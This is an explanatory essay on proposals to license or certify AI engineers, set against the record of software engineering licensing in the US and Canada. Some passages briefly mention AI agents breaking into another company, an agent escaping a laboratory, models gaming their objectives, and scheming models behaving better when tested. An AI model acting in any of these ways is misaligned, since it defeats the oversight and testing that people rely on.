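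Those managers also have strong reasons to hurry. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several large companies held back similar technology because they worried it would give false or bigoted answers. Afterwards, they feared losing the market. Sharma sees the same pattern in facial recognition. Google built a tool for identifying strangers from photographs and judged it too dangerous to release, but Clearview AI sold one. Clearview's founder had little AI expertise and worked from open-source code and published research. One company's restraint doesn't protect the public if another company will sell the product. Buyers also can't easily tell a good model from a bad one. In one study, a highly accurate model for predicting deaths from pneumonia relied on medically nonsensical assumptions, which the researchers discovered only because they had designed the model to be partly transparent.

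Sharma doubts that governments can make up for this on their own. A regulation can require developers to attack their own model before release, but it can't easily define what counts as a thorough attempt, and the best method will change. Legislators have also written technical details into law that may soon be outdated, such as thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Agencies can't match industry salaries, so they depend on advice from the companies they regulate.

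Lawsuits face other obstacles. A patient may never learn that a model delayed treatment, or may be unable to prove it. Courts may dismiss harms such as biased decisions or lost privacy as too slight in any single case. Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for content other people provide, may block other claims.

Sharma concludes that someone inside the company needs a duty to the public and the power to act on it. With enforceable standards, she writes, "a licensed AI engineer has the trump card on development decisions". Much of her evidence would also support independent inspection of finished products. She prefers to start with engineers because they can prevent a mistake, whereas an inspector may find it too late to correct it.

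### From the degree to the courtroom

Sharma describes her system as "self-governance with the force of law". Few AI degrees now include compulsory courses in safety, security or ethics. She would require such courses and have the programmes that teach them accredited. Graduates would then apply to a licensing board, which would be federal because AI products cross state borders. The board would include members of the public, and perhaps as many non-practising as practising engineers, since doctors have sometimes used their control of medical boards to keep competitors out.

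The board would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma thinks it must include training a model but leaves open whether it includes collecting the data or testing the result. She would not fix the definition in law, because the boundaries of a profession change. Nurse practitioners, for example, now do some work that only doctors used to do.

The board and professional associations would also write codes of practice. Sharma's model for these codes is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing drafts in practice and taking public comments. She calls NIST's AI standards "threadbare in comparison". Some people object that AI has no settled standards to enforce. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, and that a young profession can begin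 by forbidding the worst practices.

Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for instance, never checked the training data for bias. The board could require the engineer to take more training, impose a fine, restrict the engineer to certain work, or suspend or revoke the licence. Nobody would have to show the kind of injury that a court requires. Sharma admits that medical boards are often short of money and lenient towards doctors. She suggests funding the AI board generously and perhaps giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

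The last part is malpractice. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks what a reasonable person would have done, and it may decide that a whole industry is careless. In a malpractice case, the jury has to judge a professional by what competent members of the profession customarily do, relying on expert witnesses to establish this. American courts have refused to treat programmers this way, partly because programmers have no licence. If engineers were licensed, a patient could sue the one who built a triage model, even though the hospital was the customer. Employers would probably pay for the engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a reason not to demand reckless work.

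The same standard can also protect engineers. If the profession expects separate test results for men and women, a patient harmed because an engineer omitted them has a strong case. But the engineer has a good defence if most others omit them too, because he or she has followed custom. Sharma's malpractice rule would therefore require little of engineers until the profession had written a strict code.

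Sharma repeated the proposal after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. She had mentioned rogue agents in her article as a long-term danger, and told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that she had not expected them so soon. She said a profession would let engineers dissent "without having to resign", but called it "not a quick fix". She also put more weight than before on engineers from different companies meeting, sharing information and learning from each other. Engineers could start doing this without a new law, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

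### The American engineer's licence

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) would use a licence that already exists. In September 2023 it adopted the position that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure (NSPE, 2023). In its current statement, NSPE adds people who deploy such systems and calls for other technical staff to meet the same professional and ethical standards. It lists healthcare, transport, energy and water as examples of critical fields but gives no test for when an impact is direct. A triage model would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether a general chatbot would if someone asked it about chest pain.

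To become a professional engineer (PE) in the United States, a candidate normally needs an accredited engineering degree and then takes the Fundamentals of Engineering examination. It has 110 multiple-choice questions and lasts five hours and 20 minutes, according to IEEE's *PE Certification*. The candidate then works for about four years, usually under supervision, has a licensed engineer verify the experience, and takes a second examination, on engineering practice. In Florida, candidates may take the second examination before completing their experience, but those with two to four years of it are more likely to pass on the first attempt, according to *Why Become a Licensed Engineer?* from the state's licensing board, FBPE.

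Applying this route to AI would raise practical problems. Nogle (2025) reported in *Engineering Forum* that there were 30 practice examinations in 16 disciplines in August 2025. NCEES, the national examining body, dropped its examination for software engineers, so it would have to write a new one or ask AI engineers to take one designed for another discipline. AI companies also employ few licensed engineers who could verify a newcomer's four years of experience. The first applicants would need another way to qualify, such as a review of their past work.

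Licensed engineers must also take responsible charge of the work they approve, which means personally directing it and answering for it. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* defines this as taking part from conception to completion, and either making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough. According to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026*, North Carolina expects the engineer to have authority to change or reject the work and to know its limits. The state's rules, reproduced by Justia, bar engineers from signing or sealing work they did not direct, and allow them to take on only work for which their education or experience qualifies them, so a licensed bridge engineer couldn't sign for an AI triage model.

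Responsible charge is meant to ensure that someone answers for the whole design when different people handle its parts. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. By Sharma's account, the main civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part that someone else was managing, and assumed that this person would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected that defence and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design answers for all of it. Sharma wants the same rule for AI, covering everything from the choice of data to the final attempts to break the model.

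In a less dramatic case from the State of Minnesota, one engineer was responsible for the footings and piers of a precast concrete structure, and another for the separate concrete components. A review found that no licensed engineer was in charge of the overall structure, and the parties quickly corrected this. An AI team could leave a similar gap if one engineer tested the triage model, another designed the doctors' screen, and nobody checked that an urgent ranking reached a doctor in time.

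Holding AI engineers to "the same standards" could also mean much less than it seems to. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts 53 states and territories that exempt some engineers from licensing. A common exemption lets a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence, and an AI company might argue that this covers its staff. In *Industrial Exemptions*, NSPE asks states to abolish these exemptions. Its position on AI would therefore require a change in engineering law generally, or at least a rule that the exemptions don't cover AI.

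NSPE has also asked the federal government for third-party verification of AI, with a professional engineer in responsible charge. An outside engineer can take charge of the tests. But under NSPE's definition, someone who joins after the design is finished can't be in responsible charge of the model, so the developer would still need its own licensed engineer.

### A profession of AI Architects

In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) propose a profession with a narrower job. Most developers wouldn't need a licence, but the law would require an "AI Architect" to approve certain AI systems at set points in development and deployment. Architects would check that the team had examined its data properly, and any substantial change to the system or its surroundings would need their approval. They would also be responsible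 for the accuracy of explanations, so that a bank, for example, couldn't give a rejected borrower a convenient but false reason for the model's decision.

Most countries decide whether to regulate a profession by asking whether its members' conduct could harm the public, according to NiFhaolain and colleagues. Among the 229 regulated professions listed for Ireland, they found 69 that must carry insurance against claims for professional failures, including surgeons, solicitors and building surveyors. Members of all 69 could damage people's health, safety or rights. So can people who build AI, which is a good reason to consider regulating them too. This doesn't show that regulation made the 69 professions safer. As evidence that it did, the researchers rely mostly on how long medicine, law and civil engineering have kept such regulation. They suggest a better test for AI, which is to compare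 projects that caused harm with similar ones in which an Architect had defined tasks.

The proposal also depends on whether the law protects a title or restricts the work. If a law protects only the title "AI engineer", a company can keep the same unqualified staff and call them "model developers". Restricting the work prevents this, but somebody has to define the work precisely. In Canada, every province and territory protects the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work in its own way, and regulators have struggled to distinguish software engineering from ordinary software development. The revised American model law (NCEES, 2023) covers both people who practise engineering and people who claim to be professional engineers.

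NiFhaolain and colleagues would protect the title of Architect and reserve only the approval of systems for people who hold it. Legislators then wouldn't need to decide whether cleaning data is AI engineering, but they would have to specify which systems need approval. The researchers suggest starting with systems that governments buy. Suppliers that wanted public contracts would have to hire Architects, and legislators could see how this worked before extending it to private customers.

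### Releasing a medical model

Suppose a company wants to sell a triage model to hospitals. One engineer collects the patient records, another trains the model, and a third tests it. A senior engineer approves the release, and each hospital's engineer installs it. The model uses a method that a university researcher published. The proposals would treat these six people differently.

| Person | Sharma | NSPE | NiFhaolain and colleagues |
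|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Licence | Licence, or supervision by a licence holder | No licence |
| Collects the data | The board decides | Licence, or supervision | No licence |
| Tests the model | The board decides | Licence, or supervision | No licence |
| Approves the release | Licence | Licence | Must be an AI Architect |
| Installs it at the hospital | Unclear | Licence, or supervision | An AI Architect must approve the installation |
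| Published the method | No licence | Unclear | No licence |

Read literally, NSPE's position would require everyone who works on the model itself to hold a licence. The table instead assumes that AI would follow ordinary engineering practice, in which unlicensed staff may work under a licensed engineer.

The senior engineer might sign a statement that version 3 of the model is fit to rank adults with complete vital signs, in departments where a nurse ranks each patient first. Under rules like North Carolina's, that engineer must have had the power to change the data, the tests and the limits of use during the work, and must be able to explain them. An executive who first read the test report on the day of the release couldn't sign.

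Suppose that three days before the release, the tester finds that the model ranks 6 per cent of women with heart attacks too low, compared with 2 per cent of men (the figures are invented). The senior engineer refuses to sign. If the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, the company can't lawfully sell the model for this use. It can retrain the model, or exclude the patients the model ranks badly if the hospital can reliably identify them.

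The company might also look for a more obliging engineer. The rule against signing other people's work would slow this but not prevent it. The replacement would have to take control of the project, study the evidence and make a fresh decision, but could honestly conclude that the model is still safer than a tired nurse working alone. Sharma's malpractice standard would allow this minority opinion if responsible experts supported it.

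The company could dismiss the engineer who refused. NiFhaolain and colleagues would make that unlawful. They compare Architects to solicitors employed by companies, whose professional duties come before the company's wishes. However, a wrongful dismissal case might end long after the model had reached patients. Sharma relies more on the professional association's support and on the company's fear of being sued. Evidence is needed to determine whether such protections change what companies do.

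Refusing to approve a model can also harm patients. If the model would have found urgent patients whom nurses miss, some of them will wait longer. An engineer who risks a licence by approving a bad model, but nothing by delaying a good one, has a reason to refuse too often. Sharma welcomes the caution that malpractice liability produces, but her proposal has no matching penalty for needless delay.

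The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, published a model law in September 2026 under which states would license companies, rather than individual engineers, to provide medical care through AI, in some cases without human supervision of each patient. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would automatically get a provisional licence on its own sworn statement if the state didn't decide within 90 days. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and did not pass them. Such a law would give the senior engineer's refusal no special legal force. Sharma opposes licensing companies instead of people because it ties engineers to the firms that hold the licences, whereas an engineer with a personal licence can leave and start a competitor.

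### Unlicensed, foreign and automated work

Supporters of licensing disagree about whether AI needs a licence of its own. Sharma wants a separate federal one, and NiFhaolain and colleagues want a new profession. NSPE holds that the PE licence must be the only legal qualification for practising engineering, because separate licences for each discipline would weaken it. The choice affects who could qualify, because many people who train models studied computer science, mathematics or physics, and the usual PE route begins with an engineering degree.

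Sharma would exempt researchers and open-source contributors from licensing because they aren't selling a product to the public. She compares them to medical researchers, who can study a treatment in a laboratory without practising medicine. But a model is easier to copy than a surgeon's skill. If a volunteer publishes one and the triage company adapts it, the senior engineer has to answer for training data they may never have seen. The engineer could refuse to use any model without adequate records, which would press volunteers to keep them. If a criminal adapts the model instead, no licensed person is involved.

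The exemption is also hard to reconcile with Sharma's own examples. She warns that people can strip the safeguards from open models, and imagines a profession that forbids its members to publish highly capable ones. Such a ban would bind a licensed engineer at Meta but not an unlicensed volunteer. It is also unclear when research becomes practice. A company might run a powerful agent in its own laboratory for months before selling it, and if the agent escaped during that time, it could do damage before anyone needed a licence.

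None of the proposals includes a detailed rule for staff abroad. Suppose engineers in Toronto train the triage model and the company sells it in Texas. An American law could require a licensed person to approve every model sold in the country, wherever the team works. But under responsible charge, that person would have to direct the Canadian team throughout, not just receive its files. A requirement that everyone on the team hold an American licence would be much harder to enforce. European regulators already have to warn each other when they restrict certain professionals, as NiFhaolain and colleagues note, but these warnings help only among countries that recognise the profession.

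AI agents that write code raise a similar question about supervision. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, thinks they strengthen the case for licensing, because a single inexperienced engineer can now direct many agents and do far more damage than before. Bellack would train software engineers like architects, who spend years under licensed colleagues and pass a demanding examination but don't have to do construction work. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) is more doubtful. It argues that existing licences leave unclear what a signature means when the signer didn't produce the substance of the work. The remedies it considers include making the signer strictly liable, meaning liable even without having been careless, and certifying the process by which people and AI produce the work. Responsible charge already lets an engineer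 approve decisions that other people made under the engineer's direction. To apply it to agents, a board would have to decide how closely an engineer must follow thousands of automated decisions to count as directing them.

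## The case for a new engineering discipline without a licence

A board that licensed AI engineers would need agreed methods to examine them on. Some people propose that researchers first develop those methods, that universities teach them, and that independent bodies offer voluntary certificates, with no licence required to build AI. The best support for this proposal is the National Academies report on machine learning in safety-critical systems, which calls for a new engineering discipline.

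### The gap between two fields

The National Academies committee studied physical systems, such as automated vehicles, robots in health care and the power grid, and considered only physical harm. It left out chatbots and other purely digital systems, though it acknowledged that they can also cause harm. Many AI safety engineers at AI companies work on those digital systems. The hospital's triage assistant is a borderline case because it performs no physical actions, but the committee lists diagnostic assistance among safety-critical systems.

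The committee starts from a gap in reliability. The best image-recognition model it cites classifies 97 per cent of test photographs correctly, while a common target for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. The model's error rate is 30 million times that target. The comparison is rough, because a car that misreads one image doesn't usually crash, but the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone.

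Engineers therefore have to build a safe system from unreliable parts, for example by adding radar to back up a car's camera. As with the two locks on the lift door, the backup adds little if the same conditions make both fail. Checking for this requires someone who understands how the learned part fails as well as how to combine it with the rest of the system.

Few people have learned both machine learning and safety engineering. The National Academies committee found "minimal interaction" between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. It thinks the researchers are willing to enter dangerous fields without carefully examining the risks. Safety engineers are sceptical of learned models, and some of their standards forbid certain uses of them. The committee concluded in Finding 4-1 of its report that putting machine learning into physical systems safely "requires a new engineering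 discipline" that draws on both fields.

### Restricting a system or generalising it

According to the committee's chairman, George Pappas, the clash arises because safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system works until it is safe enough, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere (Frueh 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Pappas thinks it will take a new discipline to reconcile the two approaches.

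The National Academies committee gives the example of a driver-assistance system designed only for motorways, in daylight and good weather. The system could check the car's position by satellite, use a camera to look for fog, and stay off if either check failed. The restriction protects people only if the checks work, and the fog detector may itself be a learned model that makes mistakes.

The National Academies committee describes a drone that learned to fly a course by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the course changed slightly, putting the drone outside its intended conditions, human champions easily beat it. A safety engineer might restrict the drone to the original course, whereas a machine-learning researcher would probably train it on more courses.

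Neither response is enough for a system used among the public, because unfamiliar cases arise even in permitted conditions. For example, an adult with complete vital signs may have a disease that appears in none of the hospital's records. The committee wants such systems to detect unfamiliar cases and act cautiously. Their developers would then collect more data, retrain the model and test it again.

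Restricting a product's use can also make it harder to sell. A triage model sold for adults only is still useful, but a general chatbot limited to a few well-tested subjects would lose much of what customers pay for.

### Ten research gaps

The National Academies committee lists ten gaps that researchers need to fill, ranging from specifying what data a model needs to measuring safety in particular situations. Several concern evidence that a safety case would need. For instance, the committee wants practical ways to stop models from learning from coincidences, or at least to detect it. One model meant to tell bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Engineers can look for such mistakes by examining which parts of a picture influenced the answer, but this takes a lot of work.

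If most of the bears in the test photographs also stand in snow, the test won't reveal the problem. The National Academies committee would have a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. Safety engineers already separate testers from designers, and this would extend the practice to machine learning.

There is even less research on testing whole systems. According to the National Academies committee, researchers have mostly tested models alone, under expected conditions. They have begun to use slightly different conditions, but have largely ignored whether models recover from unexpected ones. The committee also found little guidance on evaluating a learned component after installation. At the hospital, such an evaluation would include testing whether nurses and the model still work well together after an update. The report describes the field at the end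 of 2024, so some of these gaps may have narrowed.

Governments have helped create a discipline like this before. Around 2000, American agencies began funding research on cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with physical machinery. The National Academies committee credits these programmes with a "profound impact" on health care, transport, agriculture and manufacturing, though it gives no figures. It wants a similar effort for AI in the physical world. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, makes a narrower proposal to spend $80 million to $100 million over five years on a research institute for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learning with explicit reasoning.

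### Courses and standards, but no licence

The National Academies committee wants graduate courses that combine machine learning with system safety, security and human-machine cooperation. It also wants computer science departments to teach safety engineering, and it wants training for people already at work, including regulators. Some courses already cover part of this. Carnegie Mellon University offers one, also listed as "AI Engineering", whose textbook, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), covers the design, testing and operation of whole products, including their safety.

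The National Academies committee concludes that existing guidance, including NIST's AI RMF, may not be enough when a learned model performs a safety function. It points to a draft international specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which would set requirements for AI in such functions. The specification could influence later standards for cars, machinery and process plants. The committee prefers a mix of voluntary standards and binding rules. Standards are easier to update than rules, but the committee warns that both take time to write.

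The committee does want more legal control over products. Manufacturers would have to show that a system was safe enough before it was widely used, instead of waiting for investigators to examine accidents. Self-driving cars might take the equivalent of a driving test, in traffic and in simulation. Manufacturers would report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, which would publish safety results.

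The report doesn't mention licensing engineers in its five main findings or in its chapters on safety engineering, research, standards and education. The nearest thing is a comparison with the boards that review American research on human subjects. Researchers must submit their plans to these boards and prove they have completed a course on protecting participants. The committee wants similar advance review for groups that plan to use machine learning in safety-critical systems. If that review included a course requirement, engineers would need a certificate of completion, which is far less than a licence. The committee may not have considered licensing, since its job was to set a research agenda.

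### Two programmes for AI engineering

The Software Engineering Institute (2020), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon, had started to build a discipline five years earlier. It announced that it would lead a national effort on AI engineering for defence and intelligence, with money from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It was concerned that developers often deployed AI quickly, leaving work that others found hard to reproduce or check. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021) calls AI engineering a "professional discipline", but the institute was organising research and shared practice, which don't require a legal barrier to entry.

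The institute's early papers set out open questions in the field, according to Executive Gov, a trade publication. Later work moved towards common methods. Carnegie Mellon University describes a joint centre with the defence department that aims to standardise AI engineering practice and find ways to measure trust in AI. The institute also held a workshop with federal agencies to inform a strategy for American leadership in software and AI engineering, according to NITRD (2024), the government's computing research programme.

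The Engineering Research Visioning Alliance's *AI Engineering* (2024) came out of a two-day meeting of 28 people from universities, companies and government, with funding from the National Science Foundation. It argues that engineering researchers should lead work on AI safety because engineers specialise in turning ideas into working products. They would build safety into the design of AI systems, develop ways to monitor them and intervene, and define best practice.

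However, the alliance uses "AI engineering" to mean both applying engineering methods to make AI more reliable and using AI to do engineering, such as designing computer chips or running factories. Its 12 "grand challenges" cover both, so someone could earn a degree in AI engineering while learning a great deal about manufacturing but little about hazards.

The Engineering Research Visioning Alliance wants all engineering undergraduates to learn the basics of AI, and recommends graduate programmes, short courses and certificates for people already at work. It calls its discussion of education "far from sufficient", since its meeting was mainly about research. Teaching AI to engineers would miss many of the people who build models, because they studied computer science or mathematics. The National Academies committee's plan to teach safety engineering in computer science departments would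 reach more of them.

### Yampolskiy and the safety engineers

The phrase "AI safety engineering" is older than these programmes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used it in papers from 2012 and 2013, one of them written with Joshua Fox. Yampolskiy thought it was a mistake to build machines that make moral decisions, and proposed a science of safety engineering for intelligent machines instead. Its central challenge was to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. He also wanted boards to review AI research, as they do medical research, and to restrict work that might lead to uncontrolled general intelligence.

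The National Academies committee also wants review boards, but the two proposals otherwise have little in common. The committee starts with a particular system in a particular setting and accepts that some risk will remain. Yampolskiy wanted a proof that would hold for a machine whose future design nobody knew. Researchers still can't provide such a proof even for today's large language models, which don't redesign themselves while in use.

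Some engineers who prepare safety cases for aircraft, nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles complain that AI safety researchers ignore what these industries learned from their accidents. They consider benchmarks and attempts to break a model useful evidence, but not a safety case. They would also want independent reviewers to challenge the developer's argument, and would ask who has the authority to halt deployment. They know some of AI's problems under other names. A model that earns a high score without doing what its designers intended is much like a robot that follows its instructions literally and enters a dangerous area.

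The complaint is fair about much of the field, but some researchers have tried to connect the two. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the safety of older automated systems, and other researchers have since adapted STPA to AI. AI safety researchers can also fairly answer that engineers did not develop the older methods with scheming models in mind, which, unlike valves, might behave better because someone is testing them.

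### IAPP's argument for starting early

The IAPP, which sells training and certification in AI governance, argues that organisations should build the profession before the law demands it. Its example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Privacy was already a growing field when regulators began requiring organisations to designate qualified people, yet many were still catching up long after the law took effect. The IAPP estimates the world is still short of tens of thousands of privacy professionals, and thinks earlier preparation would have reduced the shortage.

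For AI, the association would retrain people from privacy, cybersecurity and compliance, agree on a body of knowledge, and offer recognised credentials and a code of conduct. Regulators could then require organisations to appoint qualified people. IAPP expects a profession to respond to new risks faster than regulators can. That seems plausible for everyday practice, because an association can change a syllabus without waiting for a legislature.

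The privacy example supports training people early, but it also suggests that the legal requirement created much of the demand. As a middle course, the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge, but doesn't require that person to hold a licence. A similar rule for AI would leave each company to judge whether its own safety engineer was competent.

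In *Will AI Engineering Become a True Profession?*, Ambler is less hopeful that people will organise in time. Ambler wants a self-regulating profession whose members can lose their credentials, but notes that AI engineers have no recognised professional body or agreed body of knowledge. Ambler had hoped that the year 2000 computer problem would push software engineers towards such a profession, but it didn't. AI engineers may need a disaster to prompt this, much as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 encouraged higher standards in civil engineering.

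### Research first, law last

None of these groups gives a full timetable, but their proposals suggest an order. Researchers develop methods, universities teach them, certifiers examine people who want a credential, and legislators step in only if voluntary certification fails. Each step prepares for the next. If an examiner asked today how a model should recognise an unfamiliar disease, experts might disagree about the right answer. A certifier could drop a bad question the following year, but a legislature might take much longer to correct a bad law.

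The steps can overlap, since universities can teach hazard analysis now while researchers work on uncertainty. The last step is the hardest to specify, because nobody has defined failure. Supporters could set a test in advance. For example, they could ask for legislation if, after five years, most suppliers of medical AI still had no certified safety engineer, or if investigators kept finding that developers of harmful systems had skipped a hazard analysis. Without such a test, companies that dislike regulation can always ask for more time.

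### Companies that don't want to take part

The main objection is that voluntary standards bind only companies that choose to follow them. Suppose two companies sell triage models. One employs trained safety engineers, tests its model separately on women and men, and excludes children because it has too little data on them. The other skips this work, sells its model for all patients and charges less. A hospital that can't judge the evidence may well buy the second model, and the careful company then has a reason to cut its safety work.

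Supporters can reply that the law can make a standard compulsory without licensing anyone. The National Academies committee points out that the US Food and Drug Administration sets minimum standards for medical devices. If the triage model counts as a device, both companies must meet those standards. The careless company would then need people who could produce the evidence, whether or not they held a certificate. Hospitals could have a similar effect by refusing to buy a model without a safety case.

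This reply is strongest where a regulator already checks products, though the timing of those checks matters. The US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, the road safety regulator more often near the end, when changes cost more. General chatbots have no US safety regulator comparable to either. Engineers trained in the new discipline could advise a chatbot company to restrict its product, but they would have no legal power to make it.

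## The case against licensing and the record with software engineers

A licence could give safety engineers the power to block a product, because a company would need one of them to approve it. Opponents doubt this and point to software engineers. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and a national examination followed in 2013. Hardly anyone took it, and the examiners withdrew it in 2019.

### Texas adds software engineering

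Texas began requiring a PE licence to use "engineer" as a professional title in 1937, but the state board had no category for software until June 1998. A member of the committee that advised the board describes the first four years of software licensing in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002). By May 2002, 44 people held a current licence with software engineering as their speciality. Their employers included IBM, Motorola, universities and the US Air Force.

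In Texas, applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could skip both PE examinations if more licensed engineers than usual vouched for them and the board reviewed their record more closely. Texas had created this waiver to help Canadian and Mexican engineers qualify under a trade agreement. Applicants with less experience had no examination in software engineering to take.

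Some opponents had warned that companies would leave Texas, but the committee member knew of none that had. Two professors at Rice University had feared that only licence holders would be able to consult on software, which would exclude most leading researchers, and that universities would redesign their courses to please accreditors. Four years later, they reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They had renamed their "software engineering" course "software construction", but no student had asked them about licensing.

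A rule that reaches 44 people can't do much good or harm, so neither side can draw much from these first years.

### The ACM's objections

The Texas board had asked two computing associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it plan an examination. When an ACM panel asked the board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, they replied, "To assure the public safety." The panel decided that no test could do so, because software had no equivalent of building codes and engineers lacked the vocabulary to discuss whether a program was structurally sound.

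In May 1999 the ACM's council voted to oppose licensing as premature. A year later the ACM left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which it thought had become too involved in licensing. *Not Now, Not Like This* (2000), a column explaining the council's position, says the ACM's help would "lull people into thinking" that engineers knew how to keep the public safe. Some panel members had wanted to take part anyway, because they expected states to license software engineers with or without the ACM. Some also hoped that licensing would help the field mature, but the council thought the likely harm was greater. Several council members also suspected a financial motive, since programming was attracting more people than traditional engineering, and bodies that depend on licence and accreditation fees would want a share.

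The panel looked for a test that would identify people whose programs "would never endanger the public", a standard that no examination for doctors or bridge engineers can meet either. Parnas (2002), a professor of engineering who supports licensing, asks less of a licence in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*. A doctor's licence makes it very unlikely that the doctor is completely unqualified, even though it doesn't show that the doctor is the best in the world. By Parnas's standard, a licence for AI engineers would be worth having if it excluded people who, for instance, test a triage model on the same records they used to train it.

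### Knight and Leveson on safety-critical software

The ACM also set up a task force on software whose errors can kill or injure people. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, chaired it. Its members included an expert on certifying aircraft software and a vice president of an implantable medical device company. They met NSPE's leaders, the head of the examining body, safety regulators and software engineers who favoured licensing. Knight and Leveson report in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) that the task force unanimously rejected PE licences for engineers working on safety-critical software as neither practical nor effective.

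One problem was the examinations. All candidates had to take an eight-hour test of fundamentals, half of which covered general subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Students who learned these subjects would have little time left for computer science. The examiners usually took three years to update a test. They had also stopped using questions that needed subjective judgement, because candidates who lost marks on them had brought legal challenges. That left multiple-choice questions with one demonstrably correct answer, and Knight and Leveson doubted that these could measure skill in safety-critical software.

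Another problem was that most states issue a licence that says only "Professional Engineer" and leave holders to judge which work they are competent to do. If a law required a PE to approve the software in a pacemaker, a bridge specialist could sign. The board could punish that engineer, but perhaps only after patients had received the pacemaker.

According to Knight and Leveson, the exemptions for employees meant that the rules would also have missed almost everyone who designed or wrote safety-critical software. Staff at a pacemaker company could write its software without a licence, even though an independent consultant to the company might need one.

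Sharma wants licensing partly because it would expose AI engineers to malpractice claims. Knight and Leveson considered that a danger. Insurance premiums in some professions had reached $50,000 a year for one person, and over time, courts and insurers might decide what counted as good engineering. If insurers offered a discount for FMEA because jurors find a table of scores easy to follow, an engineer might use it even if she thought STPA would find more hazards. Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software-testing expert on the task force, writes in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* that licensing would probably do "serious harm to the profession".

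Knight and Leveson objected to voluntary certification for most of the same reasons. Earlier certificates for software professionals had failed because few people took notice of them. This is a problem for anyone trying to build a new discipline around voluntary credentials. The task force suggested a mix of other measures that would vary by industry, including better education, regulation and independent inspection of products.

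### The examination nobody had to take

Supporters of licensing continued without the ACM. From 2007, NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE organisations worked with NCEES, the national examining body, to promote licences for software engineers. Ten state boards sent letters supporting a new examination, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. In *Safe and secure software systems*, Laplante predicted that at least ten states would require licences for some software engineers by 2013, and that the rest would probably follow within a few years.

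The licensing examination for software engineers opened in 2013. NCEES counted 81 candidates in the first five annual sittings, or about 16 a year. That total excludes the 2018 and 2019 sittings, but only 19 people had registered for the 2018 one. NCEES reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to end this one after April 2019.

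Other small disciplines attracted more candidates. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports 15 first-time candidates for the software exam in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering, two exams also offered once a year. Tim Miller, who ran examination services at NCEES, said it was hard to attract candidates if the state boards weren't regulating the profession.

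NCEES showed that experts could agree on enough of software engineering to write an exam, but it could not show that people who passed wrote safer software. A group of 81 candidates would have been too small to test this.

### Canada's argument over a word

Canadian licensing law is stricter than American law. In most of Canada, people need a licence to practise software engineering, even as company employees, unless a licensed engineer supervises them and takes responsibility for their work. Regulators have had difficulty deciding which software work counts as engineering.

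In an early dispute, the computer science department at Memorial University of Newfoundland started a programme called "Software Engineering", and the engineering regulators sued over the name because the programme's graduates would not qualify as engineers. Meanwhile, Ontario's regulator had licensed about 300 software specialists by 2002. Few had trained in computer science, and Parnas thought many lacked essential knowledge. He also complained that no rule made clear when a software project needed a licensed engineer.

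Engineers Canada, the national body for the regulators, offers such a rule in a paper it revised in 2023. Software work counts as engineering if it involves an activity such as designing, evaluating or supervising, requires engineering principles, and concerns the protection of life, health, property, economic interests, public welfare or the environment. Work on a self-driving car's software qualifies, but work on the print function in an office program usually doesn't.

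A hospital's triage assistant would almost certainly qualify. A general chatbot is harder to classify. Its developer might call it a writing aid, but the paper tells engineers to consider foreseeable uses, which include questions about chest pain and savings. Read this way, the rule would cover almost every popular AI product and give a regulator little help in deciding where to start. The paper also isn't binding. Quebec lets people without a licence do software engineering as long as they avoid work reserved for engineers and don't claim to be engineers.

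The best-known disputes have been about titles, which are much easier to police than work. All 12 regulators declared in Engineers Canada's *Engineering regulators reiterate licensure requirements* (2022) that only licensed people could call themselves "software engineers" or "computer engineers". Google's DeepMind had already changed its job titles in Alberta, according to *Engineering is a regulated profession for a reason* (2022), an article from APEGA, the province's regulator. Engineers Canada's *Use of professional title and designations* suggests alternatives such as "data scientist" and "software specialist".

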